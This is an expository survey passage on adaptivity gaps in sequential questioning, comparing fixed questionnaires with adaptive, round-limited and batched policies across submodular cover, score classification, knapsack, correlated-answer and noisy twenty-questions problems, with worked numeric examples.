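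For repeatable items, Vondrak proves that the gap is at most 12 ln d and gives an example where it is at least 0.45 ln d. The example has d topics, each with one question that works half the time. An adaptive questioner repeats each question until it works, which takes 2d questions in total on average. A fixed sequence has to repeat every question about log₂ d times to be likely to cover all the topics. With 1,000 topics, it needs at least 6,200 questions on average, compared with 2,000 for the adaptive questioner.

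### Stopping early and choosing the next question

In the 20-topic example, the option to stop early cuts the number of questions from 20 to 11.5, and choosing the second question based on the first answer cuts it further to 2. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) separates these two effects when the goal is to identify which of several hypotheses is true. The answers are noisy and depend on the true hypothesis, so they are correlated, unlike the answers in the rest of this section. The cost is the number of questions plus a penalty L for naming the wrong hypothesis. The sequentiality gain is the saving from using the answers to decide when to stop, and the adaptivity gain is the further saving from using them to decide what to ask. Both gains are differences in cost, not ratios.

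For equally likely hypotheses and a large penalty L, the cost of the best policy of each kind is proportional to log L. Naghshvar and Javidi prove that the option to stop always at least halves this cost in the limit of large L. A questioner who fixes the number of questions in advance has to ask enough to guard against misleading answers, while one who may stop asks that many only when the answers are unclear.

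The gain from choosing questions adaptively grows in proportion to log L unless one mix of questions is ideal for every hypothesis, in which case it does not grow with L. A hypothesis's ideal mix is the one that separates it fastest from its closest rival. Naghshvar and Javidi give an example with two hypotheses and two noisy questions. The cost is at least 2 log L/1.78 for a fixed number of questions, log L/2.27 for a fixed mix with stopping, and log L/2.98 for a fully adaptive policy. Stopping reduces the cost by at least 61%, and choosing questions adaptively reduces the remaining cost by another 24%.

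### Problems where a fixed order is nearly enough

In the 20-topic example, any of 20 follow-ups may be the right one after the opening question, but a fixed order can put only one of them next. If there are just two kinds of follow-up, a fixed order can alternate between them and do only slightly worse than adaptive questioning.

The unanimous-vote problem is of this type. Voters say yes or no independently, with known probabilities, and the questioner wants to know whether they all agree. The questioner stops at the first disagreement. If every answer so far is yes, the best voter to ask next is the one most likely to say no, and vice versa.

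Suppose a questioner needs to hear at least one yes and one no. One voter always says no, and there is a large supply of others who say yes half the time. An adaptive questioner begins with one of the others. If the answer is yes, the questioner asks the voter who always says no and finishes in two questions. If the answer is no, the questioner keeps asking the others until one says yes, which takes two more questions on average. The overall average is 2.5 questions.

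A fixed order takes 3 questions on average, wherever it places the voter who is certain to say no. If that voter comes first, the questioner then needs to ask two undecided voters on average to hear a yes. If that voter comes second, half of the interviews end with that voter's answer, and the other half need two more questions on average.

The ratio of 3 to 5/2 is 1.2, and Duman Keles, Hellerstein and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem* that the gap is at most 1.2 plus an amount that vanishes as the number of voters grows. They also give a fast way to find the best fixed order. It starts from a greedy order, which always picks the voter most likely to end the questioning, and departs from the greedy rule in at most one place. In *On Extensions of the Unanimous Vote Problem*, Brody, Diwan and colleagues (2026) let the questioner ask each voter any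 number of times and get a fresh answer each time. The gap is then exactly 1.2, and adapting never saves more than half a question on average. They checked the inequalities behind these upper bounds in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

Score classification covers many practical questionnaires, such as a checklist that sorts patients into low, medium and high risk. The questioner adds up points but needs to know only which class the total falls in. With ten one-point questions and classes of 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 points, the class must be medium after four yes answers and four no answers, whatever the last two answers would be. Every answer is useful, since a yes helps to rule out the lower classes and a no helps to rule out the higher ones.

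*Non-Adaptive Stochastic Score Classification and Explainable Halfspace Evaluation* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) proves that, when answers are independent, a fixed order with stopping costs at most a constant times as much as the best adaptive policy, for any costs, weights and number of classes. The order merges two lists, one that collects points quickly and one that quickly establishes which points the respondent will not get, so that each accounts for about half of the total cost. This order does not depend on the class boundaries, so a clinic could move its cut-offs without changing it. In the paper's experiments, the fixed order cost nearly as little as the best earlier adaptive methods, and on many problems it cost less. For d scores, each with its own cut-off, the guarantee weakens to a factor of order d² log d, regardless of the number of questions.

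Plank and Schewior (2022), in *Simple Algorithms for Stochastic Score Classification with Small Approximation Ratios*, bound the adaptivity gap for the case where every yes is worth one point. They sort the questions once by cost divided by the chance of a yes and once by cost divided by the chance of a no. Interleaving the two orders costs at most 6 times as much as the best adaptive policy, and adding a third order, sorted by cost alone, lowers the factor to 5.83. They also show that the gap is at least 1.5, and that it is exactly 1.5 when all questions cost the same and the questioner only wants to know whether at least k answers are yes.

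### Asking in rounds

When one fixed order takes too many questions, a questioner may be able to avoid full adaptivity by revising the order a few times. Let Q be the target value, measured by a monotone submodular function that takes only whole numbers. If the goal is to cover a list of topics, Q is the number of topics. In each round, the questioner puts the remaining questions in order and asks them until the value passes a threshold. A one-round policy is a fixed order with stopping. The questioner checks the answers during a round to know when to stop, so the questions can't all be sent at once.

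Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for independent answers, r rounds can bring the expected cost within a factor of about Q^(1/r) of the fully adaptive cost. Their bound also contains logarithms of Q, of the number of questions and of the highest price. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) removes the logarithms of the number of questions and the highest price, which leaves a bound of order Q^(1/r) · log Q. With one round and d topics, this is of order d log d, much closer to the lower bound of d/2 than Vondrak's d².

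For a target of 1,000 topics, the main factor falls quickly. The actual guarantees are weaker because the table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9.

| Rounds | Q^(1/r) for Q = 1,000 | Topics still missing after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 32 | fewer than 32, then none |
| 3 | 10 | fewer than 100, then fewer than 10, then none |

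The algorithm of Ghuge and colleagues works as follows:

1. Set the threshold for the round so that the shortfall, which is the value still missing, shrinks by a factor of Q^(1/r).
2. Build the list without asking anything. Give each unlisted question a score by simulating answers to the questions already on the list, and add the question with the highest score. Repeat until every question is on the list.
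3. Ask the questions in that order until the value passes the threshold.
4. Take the real answers as given, reduce the target by what they have already achieved, and start the next round.

The score is the share of the remaining shortfall that a question would close per unit of cost:

score(q) = (1/c_q) · E[ (f(S ∪ {q}) − f(S)) / (Q − f(S)) ],

where c_q is the cost of q, S stands for the simulated answers, and simulations that have already passed the threshold count as zero.

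With two rounds in the 20-topic example, the first threshold is 15.5 topics. The opening question scores 19/20 and each topic question scores 1/20, so the opening question comes first. It covers 19 topics, which passes the threshold and ends the round. In the second round, only the question on the missing topic has a positive score. Two rounds therefore take two questions, the same number as the adaptive strategy.

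The factor Q^(1/r) arises because the questioner must choose questions without seeing the answers. Suppose the questioner has fixed part of a list that would leave an average shortfall of Δ. For any set of answers, a limited set of follow-ups would close a good share of the shortfall, but different answers call for different follow-ups. In their proof, Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly draw simulated answers and add the follow-ups that suit each draw. About Q/Δ draws are enough. If the follow-ups already on the list did little for a typical new draw, adding the new ones would raise the total value by an amount proportional to Δ. This can happen only about Q/Δ times, since the total cannot exceed Q.

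Without seeing the answers, a questioner therefore needs few questions to make progress while the shortfall is large, but many near the end. A questioner with r rounds can look at the answers before that number grows. Each round starts with a smaller shortfall than the last and stops when it has shrunk by a factor of Q^(1/r), so the number of questions in any round, relative to what a fully adaptive questioner would need, stays near that factor.

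Agarwal and colleagues also construct problems where every r-round policy needs at least on the order of Q^(1/r)/r³ times as many questions as the adaptive one. They do this by nesting the 20-topic example inside itself. A simplified version has 1,024 topics in 32 blocks of 32. The opening question covers everything except one random block. Each block has a question that covers all but one random topic in it, and each topic has a question of its own. An adaptive questioner needs three questions.

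A questioner with two rounds can revise the order only once. Revising right after the first question leaves a search through the topics of one block, and revising later requires searching through the block questions first. Either plan takes 18.5 questions on average. A single fixed order takes more than 500, because the last missing topic could be any of the 1,024. The actual construction uses many blocks, any two of which are either nested or barely overlap, which rules out shortcuts. Its adaptive policy needs only r + 1 rounds, so one extra round can account for the whole gap. The bound is weak for moderate targets because of the division by r³. At Q = 1,000 and three rounds, Q^(1/r)/r³ is about 0.4, which is no restriction.

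Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithm on set-cover problems with about 1,200 items, built from real data. The cost fell sharply as they raised the number of rounds from one to a few, and six or seven rounds did nearly as well as full adaptivity.

If each round's questions must be sent as a single batch, a policy with r rounds can guarantee reaching the target only if, in general, its last batch contains all the remaining questions, because any smaller set might fail, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Ghuge and colleagues therefore let the questioner miss the target with a small probability η. With the same number of rounds, the bound on the number of questions then grows by a factor of r/η, which is 30 for three rounds and a 10% chance of failure. Doubling the number of rounds avoids most of this increase. There are also guarantees for limited rounds in adaptive submodular problems,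 where the answers may be correlated.

### A time limit and questions of random length

A questioner who has limited time and does not know how long each answer will take faces the stochastic knapsack problem, with the interview time as the capacity. The aim is again to collect as much value as possible, and the adaptivity gap stays bounded no matter how many questions there are. In the three-item example of Dean and colleagues, checking the time once, after the first item, gives the whole benefit of adapting.

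Barak and Talgam-Cohen study how much a few such looks help in general. They focus on the harsher version, where running over time forfeits everything, as when a respondent abandons an online form before submitting it. Without any looks, the questioner must fix the order and number of questions in advance. A single look can raise the expected value by a factor of up to 1 + ln 2, about 1.69, and this limit is exact.

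Full adaptivity can double the value in some of these problems, so in some of them it must be at least 2/1.69, or 1.18, times as good as one look. The proven upper bound on this factor is 8.26, barely below the 8.47 for no looks. A second or third look could therefore add a little or a lot.

The guarantee improves with more looks, and the number of looks needed depends on the desired precision ε, not on the number of questions. In the harsher version, a policy with somewhat more than 1/ε looks comes within a factor of 6.44 + √ε of full adaptivity. If running over time loses only the unfinished question, the factor is 3 + ε.

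The proof for the harsher version treats long and short questions separately. Long questions take at least a fraction ε of the available time on average. Only a limited number of them are likely to fit, so a limited number of looks is enough to follow the best adaptive policy for them almost exactly. For short questions, the factor is 8 with no looks and 6.75 with one, and it approaches 2e, about 5.44, as the number of looks grows. Combining the two kinds adds 1 to this limit, which gives the 6.44.

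## Theorems for correlated answers

One person's answers to a survey are correlated because they all depend on the same values, so the constant bounds for independent answers do not apply. No constant bound holds for correlated answers in general, because in some problems the gap grows without limit as the number of questions grows.

The gap can grow this large because, when answers are correlated, an interviewer can use one answer to choose the next question. A fixed questionnaire collects the same information, but its questions are all chosen in advance.

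### Finding a threshold

Suppose an interviewer wants to know the highest rent a respondent would accept, out of 16 equally likely levels. The 15 available questions are "Is your limit above level c?" for c from 1 to 15. A yes at level 8 implies a yes at every lower level.

An adaptive interviewer asks about level 8 first, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and finds the limit in 4 questions. A fixed questionnaire needs all 15, because without the question about level c, the interviewer cannot distinguish respondents with limits c and c + 1, who answer every other question the same way.

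A fixed order with stopping does better. The best one goes up the levels one at a time and stops at the first "no". A respondent with limit 1 needs one question, a respondent with limit 2 needs two, and so on up to limits 15 and 16, which both need 15. The average is 8.4 questions, about twice as many as adaptive questioning needs.

Golovin and Krause use this problem, with n questions and n + 1 positions, to show that the gap can be of order n/log n. To identify a position in the middle of the range, the interviewer must ask the questions just below and just above it. After n/4 questions in any fixed order, the chance of having asked at least one of these is no more than about 1/2, so at least half of the respondents need more than n/4 questions. The average is therefore at least n/8, even if the interviewer stops as soon as the position is known, while an adaptive interviewer who halves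 the range each time needs about log₂ n questions. With 1,024 positions, the best fixed order takes 512.5 questions on average and the adaptive interviewer takes 10.

In this problem, the share of levels ruled out is adaptive submodular, but that property does not keep the gap small. The gap also depends on which questions are available, since four fixed questions about the binary digits of the level would identify it as well as four adaptive ones.

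If the interviewer has a budget instead of a target, the gap depends on the scoring. Four fixed questions can at best split the 16 levels into four groups of three and one group of four.

| Score after 4 questions | Adaptive | Best fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the right level | 100% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Bits of uncertainty removed | 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Levels ruled out | 15 | 12.75 | 1.2 |

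With 10 questions and 1,024 levels, the three ratios become 93, 2.9 and 1.1. Ten fixed questions can rule out about nine tenths of the levels, so an interviewer who needs only a rough idea of the limit loses little by fixing the questions, while one who needs the exact level loses nearly everything.

### A question that points to another question

Suppose a respondent cares deeply about exactly one of 100 issues. The interviewer may ask two of 101 available questions. One asks which issue the respondent cares about, and the other 100 each ask about a different issue in detail. A detailed question gets a useful answer only if it is about the issue the respondent cares about.

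An adaptive interviewer who asks which issue matters and then asks about that issue always succeeds. A fixed pair of detailed questions succeeds for 2% of respondents, and replacing one of them with the question of which issue matters lowers this to 1%. The adaptive interviewer therefore succeeds 50 times as often as the better fixed pair.

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an example with a pointer item and n other items. The pointer holds a random number from 1 to n, and only the item with that number is worth anything. The questioner may pick two items, and the total value is the sum of their values. The gap is at least n/2. With independent answers, a sum has a gap of exactly 1, so the whole gap here comes from correlation.

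The proof of the 1.58 bound fails for correlated answers because it assumes that each answer has its usual probability whenever the policy asks the question. The detailed housing question has a 1% chance of a useful answer on average, but the adaptive interviewer asks it only when housing is the issue that matters, which raises the chance to 100%.

The pointer problem isn't adaptive submodular, because each detailed question has an expected gain of 1/100 before the pointing question, and one of them has a gain of 1 afterwards. A greedy questioner therefore does badly. If the greedy rule counts only useful answers on the issues, the pointing question has no immediate value, so the questioner never asks it and succeeds 2% of the time, the same as the fixed pair.

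A larger budget shrinks this gap. With k questions, the best fixed questionnaire succeeds with probability k/100, so 20 questions bring the ratio down to 5.

Without adaptive submodularity, finding a good adaptive policy can be computationally intractable. Golovin and Krause prove that, even for some problems whose value is a sum, no efficient algorithm can come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best adaptive policy, for any ε above 0. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, does not collapse to its second level, as most complexity theorists believe.

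### Bags of doubling size

The threshold problem has a large gap when the goal is to reach a target, and the pointer problem lacks adaptive submodularity. Golovin and Krause wrote that they had no lower bound on the gap for a fixed budget in general. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) gives an example with both a budget and adaptive submodularity.

A random process sorts items into k bags of sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on. The questioner does not know which item is in which bag and may pick k items. Picking an item reveals every other item in its bag. The value is the number of different bags the picks come from. In an interview, the bags could be a respondent's concerns, some of which come up in thousands of possible questions and others in only one or two.

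The paper's formulas for the number of items and the size of the largest bag are inconsistent. If there are k bags and the sizes double from 1, the largest bag holds 2^(k−1) items and all the bags together hold 2^k − 1. With 16 bags, there are 65,535 items, with 32,768 in the largest bag.

An adaptive questioner with 16 picks reaches all 16 bags, because each pick reveals a whole bag and the next pick comes from outside the revealed bags.

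For a fixed set, any 16 items are as good as any others, because the sorting is random. About eight of them land in the largest bag, four in the second largest and two in the third. The chance of reaching a bag that holds a share p of the items is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, almost exactly. Adding this up over the bags gives

0.99998 + 0.990 + 0.882 + 0.644 + 0.398 + 0.223 + … ≈ 4.38.

The ratio is 16/4.38, or about 3.7. In general, a fixed set of k items reaches about log₂ k + 1/3 bags, so the ratio grows roughly as k/log₂ k, without limit.

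The problem is nevertheless adaptive submodular. Every item outside the revealed bags has an expected gain of 1 and every item inside them has a gain of 0, so gains can only fall as answers come in. Greedy adaptive questioning is therefore guaranteed at least 63% of the best adaptive value, and here it achieves all of it. But adaptive submodularity does not limit the adaptivity gap, whereas diminishing returns with independent answers both limit the gap and guarantee a good greedy policy.

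The ratio grows slowly with the number of items, because each additional bag doubles the number of items needed. With 1,023 items, there are 10 bags and the ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 10 needs about 64 bags and more than 10¹⁹ items. The pointer problem reaches a ratio of 10 with 20 detailed questions and one pointing question.

### How far a fixed questionnaire can fall behind

Fujii and Sakaue bound the gap with two numbers that each measure one way in which a fixed questionnaire can fall behind.

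The adaptive submodularity ratio, γ, measures how much earlier answers raise the value of later questions. Each policy has a fraction whose numerator is the sum of the expected gains its questions would have if asked first, each weighted by the probability that the policy asks that question. The denominator is the value the policy achieves. γ is the smallest of these fractions over all policies that ask at most k questions. It equals 1 if the problem is adaptive submodular, and it is small if some policy can use early answers to find valuable questions.

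The supermodularity ratio, β, measures overlap among the questions in a fixed questionnaire. It is the smallest ratio, over all sets of at most k questions, of the set's value to the sum of its questions' separate values. It equals 1 if the questions never duplicate one another and can fall to 1/k if they all provide the same information.

Three inequalities connect the best adaptive policy to the best fixed questionnaire:

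adaptive value ≤ (1/γ) · Σ P(q asked) · Δ(q),

Σ P(q asked) · Δ(q) ≤ sum of the k largest gains Δ(q),

sum of the k largest gains ≤ (1/β) · best fixed value.

Here, Δ(q) is the expected gain of question q before any answers. The first and third inequalities follow from the definitions of γ and β. The second holds because the policy asks at most k questions and asks each with probability at most 1. Together, the three inequalities imply that the instance gap is at most 1/(βγ).

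The bag example meets this bound exactly. The problem is adaptive submodular, so γ is 1. Each item is worth 1 bag on its own, but 16 fixed items are worth only 4.38 bags together, so β is 4.38/16 and the bound is 16/4.38. The whole gap comes from overlap among the fixed items, which the adaptive questioner can avoid.

In the pointer problem the overlap is zero, so β is 1. The adaptive policy asks each of the n detailed questions with probability 1/n, and each has an expected gain of 1/n at the start. Weighted by these probabilities, the gains sum to 1/n. The policy achieves 1, so γ is 1/n. If the pointer item has no value of its own, the bound is n and the true ratio is n/2.

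For an adaptive submodular problem, the bound is 1/β, which can be as large as k. The bags come within a logarithmic factor of that.

One of Fujii and Sakaue's applications shows that correlated answers do not always produce a large gap. A firm picks k advertisements from a larger selection and sees which customers each one wins over. In the linear threshold model, at most one advertisement can work on any given customer, so the results are correlated, since a customer who ignores one advertisement is more likely to respond to another. Because no two advertisements win over the same customer, Fujii and Sakaue can prove that γ is at least (k + 1)/2k. The gap is therefore at most 2k/(k + 1), which is always below 2.

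### Screening questions

Many questionnaires begin a topic with a screening question, such as whether the respondent owns a car, and skip the rest of the topic if the answer is no. Ghuge, Moondra and Singh (2026), in *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations*, analyse a problem with the same structure, which they call graph probing.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. Each vertex is active or inactive independently of the others, and an edge is active if at least one of its two ends is. The questioner cannot check vertices directly but can probe an edge to learn whether it is active. The goal is to find k active edges with as few probes as possible. The results of different probes are correlated only when the edges share a vertex.

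Their lower bound on the gap uses a graph of n vertices made of separate stars, each with a center joined to k outer vertices, where k is about √n. The outer vertices are never active, and each center is active with probability ln n/√n, so the edges of a star are either all active or all inactive. In an interview, a star would be a topic with k questions that are either all relevant to the respondent or all irrelevant.

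An adaptive questioner probes one edge in each star until it finds an active edge, then probes the rest of that star. There are about √n stars with about √n edges each, so this takes at most about 2√n probes if any star is active. The chance that no star is active is only about 1/n.

A fixed order with stopping cannot use this method. Each edge is active with probability ln n/√n, so the first n/(2 ln n) probes in any fixed order include only k/2 active edges on average. They therefore include k or more with probability at most 1/2, and the expected number of probes is at least n/(4 ln n). Dividing this by the adaptive number gives a gap of order √n/log n.

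With 10,000 vertices, there are 99 stars of 100 edges, and each star is active with probability about 9%. The adaptive questioner needs about 11 probes to find an active star and about 110 in total. The proof shows only that a fixed order needs at least 271 probes. A fixed order that goes through the stars one after another takes about 1,090 probes, ten times as many as the adaptive questioner.

The adaptive policy here stays with the same star after a usable answer, because that answer guarantees 99 more. This is the opposite of the best policy for independent answers, which in the earlier interview with ten topics was to move on to the next topic after a usable answer.

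If the answers were independent, the gap for finding k active items would be bounded by a constant. Ghuge, Moondra and Singh also cite a proof that, under arbitrary correlations, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an adaptive policy within a factor of about n^0.16 of the best one. For graph probing, they give an efficient adaptive algorithm that is within a factor of order log k of the best. For fixed orders under arbitrary correlations, they get within a factor of 4.642 of the best fixed order, rather than of the best adaptive policy.

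### Deciding when to close a batch

Interviewers who cannot wait for every answer may still be able to send questions in a few batches. For a budget of k questions and an adaptive submodular value, Esfandiari and colleagues give an algorithm, semi-adaptive greedy, that chooses the size of each batch.

It builds a batch one question at a time. For each remaining question, the algorithm computes the expected gain, averaged over all the answers that the batch might receive. It adds the question with the highest average, and then calculates a measure that the paper calls the information gap:

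information gap = max_q E[ Δ(q | Ψ) ] / E[ max_q Δ(q | Ψ) ].

Here, Ψ stands for the answers already seen together with the unseen answers to the current batch, and the average is over the unseen ones. The numerator is the gain from the best question the algorithm could choose without seeing those answers. The denominator is the average gain from the best question if the algorithm could see them first. The ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the batch is empty. The batch keeps growing as long as the ratio is at least 1 − ε, for a small ε chosen beforehand, because seeing the answers would hardly improve the next choice. Once the ratio falls below 1 − ε, the algorithm sends the batch, reads the answers and starts a new batch.

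If every question covers a separate topic and the answers give no information about one another, the ratio stays at 1 and the algorithm sends all k questions together. In the bags example, after one unseen pick, a second pick has a 1/3 chance of landing in the same bag, so its expected gain is 2/3. A questioner who saw the result of the first pick could always find an item worth 1. The ratio is therefore 2/3, and with ε = 0.1 the algorithm closes the batch after a single item. The same happens after every later pick, because the largest remaining bag always holds more than half of the remaining items.

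The resulting policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the value of the best adaptive policy. Each question it adds is worth, on average, at least 1 − ε times as much as the best question given all the answers so far, so the usual proof for the greedy policy still works, with a loss of at most ε.

Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that about log n · log k rounds are enough, where n is the number of available questions. Suppose the best remaining question has an expected gain of D when a batch begins. The batch closes only when the ratio has dropped below 1 − ε, so every question's average gain is then less than (1 − ε) · D. Each question therefore has at least an ε/2 chance of falling below (1 − ε/2) · D once the answers are in. On average, at least a fraction ε/2 of the best questions drop out in each round, and after a number of rounds proportional to log n, none are likely to be left.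 The highest available gain is then below (1 − ε/2) · D. After about log k such reductions, it is so small that k more questions would add almost nothing.

The constants in this argument are large. With ε = 0.1, a budget of 1,000 questions and a million questions to choose from, the proof's formula gives about 75,000 rounds, whereas asking one question at a time takes 1,000. The theorem shows how slowly the number of rounds has to grow for very large problems, but it gives no useful figure for an ordinary survey. *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (2021) shows that, under an added condition on the value function, a number of batches of the same order is enough to reach a constant share of the best adaptive value.

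The bag example also proves that no method can guarantee a constant share of the adaptive value with fewer than order log n rounds. A batch of b items reaches at most about log₂ b + 1.3 new bags, however many bags earlier batches have revealed, so large batches waste most of their items. The following limits apply to 16 bags and 16 picks split into equal batches.

| Rounds | Picks per round | Bags reached on average |
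|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 8 | at most 6.8 |
| 4 | 4 | at most 10.0 |
| 8 | 2 | at most 13.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 |

With k bags, where k is about log₂ n, the number of rounds needed to keep a constant share of the value is proportional to k. Esfandiari and colleagues show that with a fixed batch size r, the guaranteed share is at most on the order of (log² r)/r.

### Rounds when the goal is a target

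Greedy adaptive questioning also works well for adaptive submodular problems when the goal is to reach a target value with as few questions as possible. Golovin and Krause had claimed a logarithmic guarantee, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that the greedy policy asks at most about log(nQ/η) times as many questions as the best adaptive policy, where Q is the target and η is the smallest amount by which a policy can fall short of it. Their semi-adaptive version matches this bound up to a constant factor in about log n · log(nQ/η) rounds. If questions have different costs, the bound also grows with the highest cost. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) criticises this dependence and extends the analysis to higher moments of the cost, which give more weight to the respondents who need the most questions.

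In their 2021 paper on rounds, Ghuge and colleagues instead assume that the respondent is one of s known types, each with a complete list of answers. The answers may be correlated in any way, and the problem need not be adaptive submodular. With r rounds, the expected cost is at most of order s^(1/r) · (log s + r log Q) times the cost of the best adaptive policy. For independent answers, the corresponding main factor is Q^(1/r), with the target Q in place of the number of types s.

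In the threshold problem, s^(1/r) arises because the interviewer divides the remaining levels into about s^(1/r) groups in each round. With 16 levels and two rounds, an interviewer can first ask about levels 4, 8 and 12 together, which leaves four possible levels, and then ask the three questions that separate them. This takes 6 questions, compared with 15 in one round and 4 when the interviewer chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. The table shows the number of questions for 1,024 levels if the interviewer asks each round's questions as a single batch.

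| Rounds | Groups per round | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 32 | 62 |
| 3 | 10 or 11 | 28 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |

The general algorithm ranks questions by a score with two parts. The first is the share of the remaining target that a question is expected to cover, as in the algorithm for independent answers. The second is the chance that the respondent doesn't give the most common answer, because any other answer rules out at least half of the remaining types. The score needs both parts because a questioner can reach the target either by collecting value directly or by first identifying the respondent's type, after which the right questions are known. A round ends when the number of possible types has fallen by a factor of s^(1/r), or earlier if the questioner reaches the target.

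The paper also proves that, for some problems, every r-round policy costs at least on the order of s^(1/r)/(r² log s) times as much as the best adaptive policy. This holds even with unlimited computing power, so any general bound must depend on the number of types.

A bound in terms of s would be almost useless for independent answers, because thirty independent yes/no questions allow about a billion types. The bound is most useful when a survey designer believes that people fall into a moderate number of groups. In tests of identifying a respondent's type, with about 400 types from real data and 10,000 artificial ones, about six rounds did as well as full adaptivity. The costs were typically within 50% of a lower limit that applies to every policy.

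## Theorems showing when a fixed questionnaire loses nothing

Correlated answers can make the gap arbitrarily large, but they do not always create one. A fixed questionnaire matches the best adaptive policy if the answers do not change how much the remaining questions would reveal. It can also do as well if the questioner may ask about any group of possibilities, because one question can then replace several follow-ups.

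### Ratings with normally distributed errors

Suppose a respondent rates flats that differ in several attributes, and each rating is a weighted sum of the flat's attributes plus a random error. The questioner wants to learn the weights, θ, which have a normal prior with covariance matrix Σ. The errors are independent and normal with known variance σ². The ratings are correlated because they all depend on the same weights.

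Write the attributes of the k rated flats as the rows of a matrix X, and the ratings as a vector y. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ after the ratings is proportional to

exp( −½ (θ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − m) − |y − Xθ|² / 2σ² ),

where m is the prior mean. The terms that are quadratic in θ fix the width of this distribution, and y does not occur in them. The ratings occur only in terms that shift its center. The new distribution is therefore normal with covariance (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹, whatever the respondent said.

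The entropy of a normal distribution with covariance S in d dimensions is ½ log₂((2πe)ᵈ det S), which does not depend on its center. Subtracting the entropy after the ratings from the entropy before them gives

information gain = ½ log₂ det( I + ΣXᵀX/σ² ).

If all the weights have the same prior variance τ² and are independent, this is ½ log₂ det(I + (τ²/σ²) XᵀX).

The formula also holds on every branch of an adaptive policy's decision tree, with that branch's flats in X. The policy's expected gain is an average over branches, so it cannot exceed the gain on the best branch. A fixed questionnaire with that branch's flats achieves the same gain as the branch, so the instance gap is exactly 1.

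For example, let location be +1 for central and −1 for the outskirts, and let style be +1 for modern, 0 for in between and −1 for old. The location and style weights have prior means of zero and prior variances of 4 and 1, respectively. The error variance is 1. The questioner may ask for two ratings.

| Flats rated (location, style) | Determinant | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 27 | 2.38 |
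| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 14 | 1.90 |
| (1, 1) twice | 11 | 1.73 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 10 | 1.66 |

An adaptive questioner might start with the central modern flat. If the respondent rates it 3 points above average, the best guesses for the weights are 2 and 0.5. If the rating is 3 points below average, the best guesses are −2 and −0.5. The weights' variances after the rating are 1.33 and 0.83 in both cases. Asking about the central old flat would then give another 1.08 bits, and asking about the first flat again only 0.44, so the second question is the same after either rating.

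The same argument covers any score that depends only on the covariance, including the expected squared error of the estimated weights. It also applies when the goal is a target level of precision, because the questioner can calculate in advance how many ratings are needed.

The result needs all of its assumptions. If the scale stops at 10, a rating of 10 reveals less than a rating of 6, so the best next question depends on earlier answers. The same is true if the questioner does not know the size of the errors or which attributes count, as in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026). Earlier answers also matter when the goal is only to recommend a flat, because the questioner can stop asking about location after one very high or very low rating, but not after a middling one.

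### Asking about any set of positions

In the rent example with 16 levels, a fixed questionnaire needed 15 threshold questions and an adaptive interviewer needed four. The difference disappears if the interviewer may ask about any set of levels. Number the levels from 0 to 15 and write each number with four binary digits. The four questions are whether each digit is a 1:

1. Is your level between 8 and 15?
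2. Is it between 4 and 7, or between 12 and 15?
3. Is it 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 or 15?
4. Is it an odd number?

A respondent at level 11, which is 1011 in binary, answers yes, no, yes, yes, and no other level produces those answers.

With error-free answers, this trick works for any decision tree. Every respondent reaches exactly one node at each level of the tree, so the questioner can merge that level's questions into one. In the earlier example with four types of respondent, the two follow-up questions merge into "Are you type 1 or type 3?" Together with the opening question, this identifies every type, so two fixed questions are enough.

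Variani, Lahouel and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization*, compare interval questions with digit questions for locating a target on a line of length 1. If each of n fixed questions must ask about a single interval, the worst-case error is at least 1/(2(n + 1)). Fixed digit questions reduce it to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the same as adaptive halving. With ten questions, the worst-case error is at least 0.045 for interval questions and about 0.0005 for digit questions.

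### Noisy answers

Merging fails if some answers are wrong, because a respondent's place in the tree then depends on the errors as well as the truth. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman proved in *Twenty Questions with Noise* (2012) that a fixed list can still match the best adaptive policy when policies are scored by expected entropy.

In this model, the target is a point on a continuous scale, and the questioner may ask whether it lies in any set made up of intervals. The chance of each answer depends only on whether the target is in the set. Let u be the probability, given the answers so far, that the target is in the set. The expected information gain of a question depends on u alone. Its maximum, C, is the capacity, the most information that one noisy answer can carry on average. If respondents answer wrongly with probability ε, whichever answer is true, then C = 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) is the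 entropy of an event with probability ε. In that case, a question achieves the maximum when u is ½. With 10% wrong answers, C is 0.53 bits.

No question can reduce entropy by more than C on average, so after N questions the expected entropy is at least its starting value minus N·C. A policy reaches this limit if each of its questions has the best value of u. Bisection does this adaptively by asking whether the target lies below the current median. A fixed questionnaire can do it by asking for the binary digits of the target's position, which Jedynak and colleagues call the dyadic policy. On a scale where all positions are equally likely at the start, answers about earlier digits give no information about the next one, so its probability of being 1 is still ½. The two policies therefore reduce expected entropy by the same amount. With symmetric errors, each fixed question reduces the entropy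 by exactly C whatever the answer, whereas under bisection the reduction varies with the answers.

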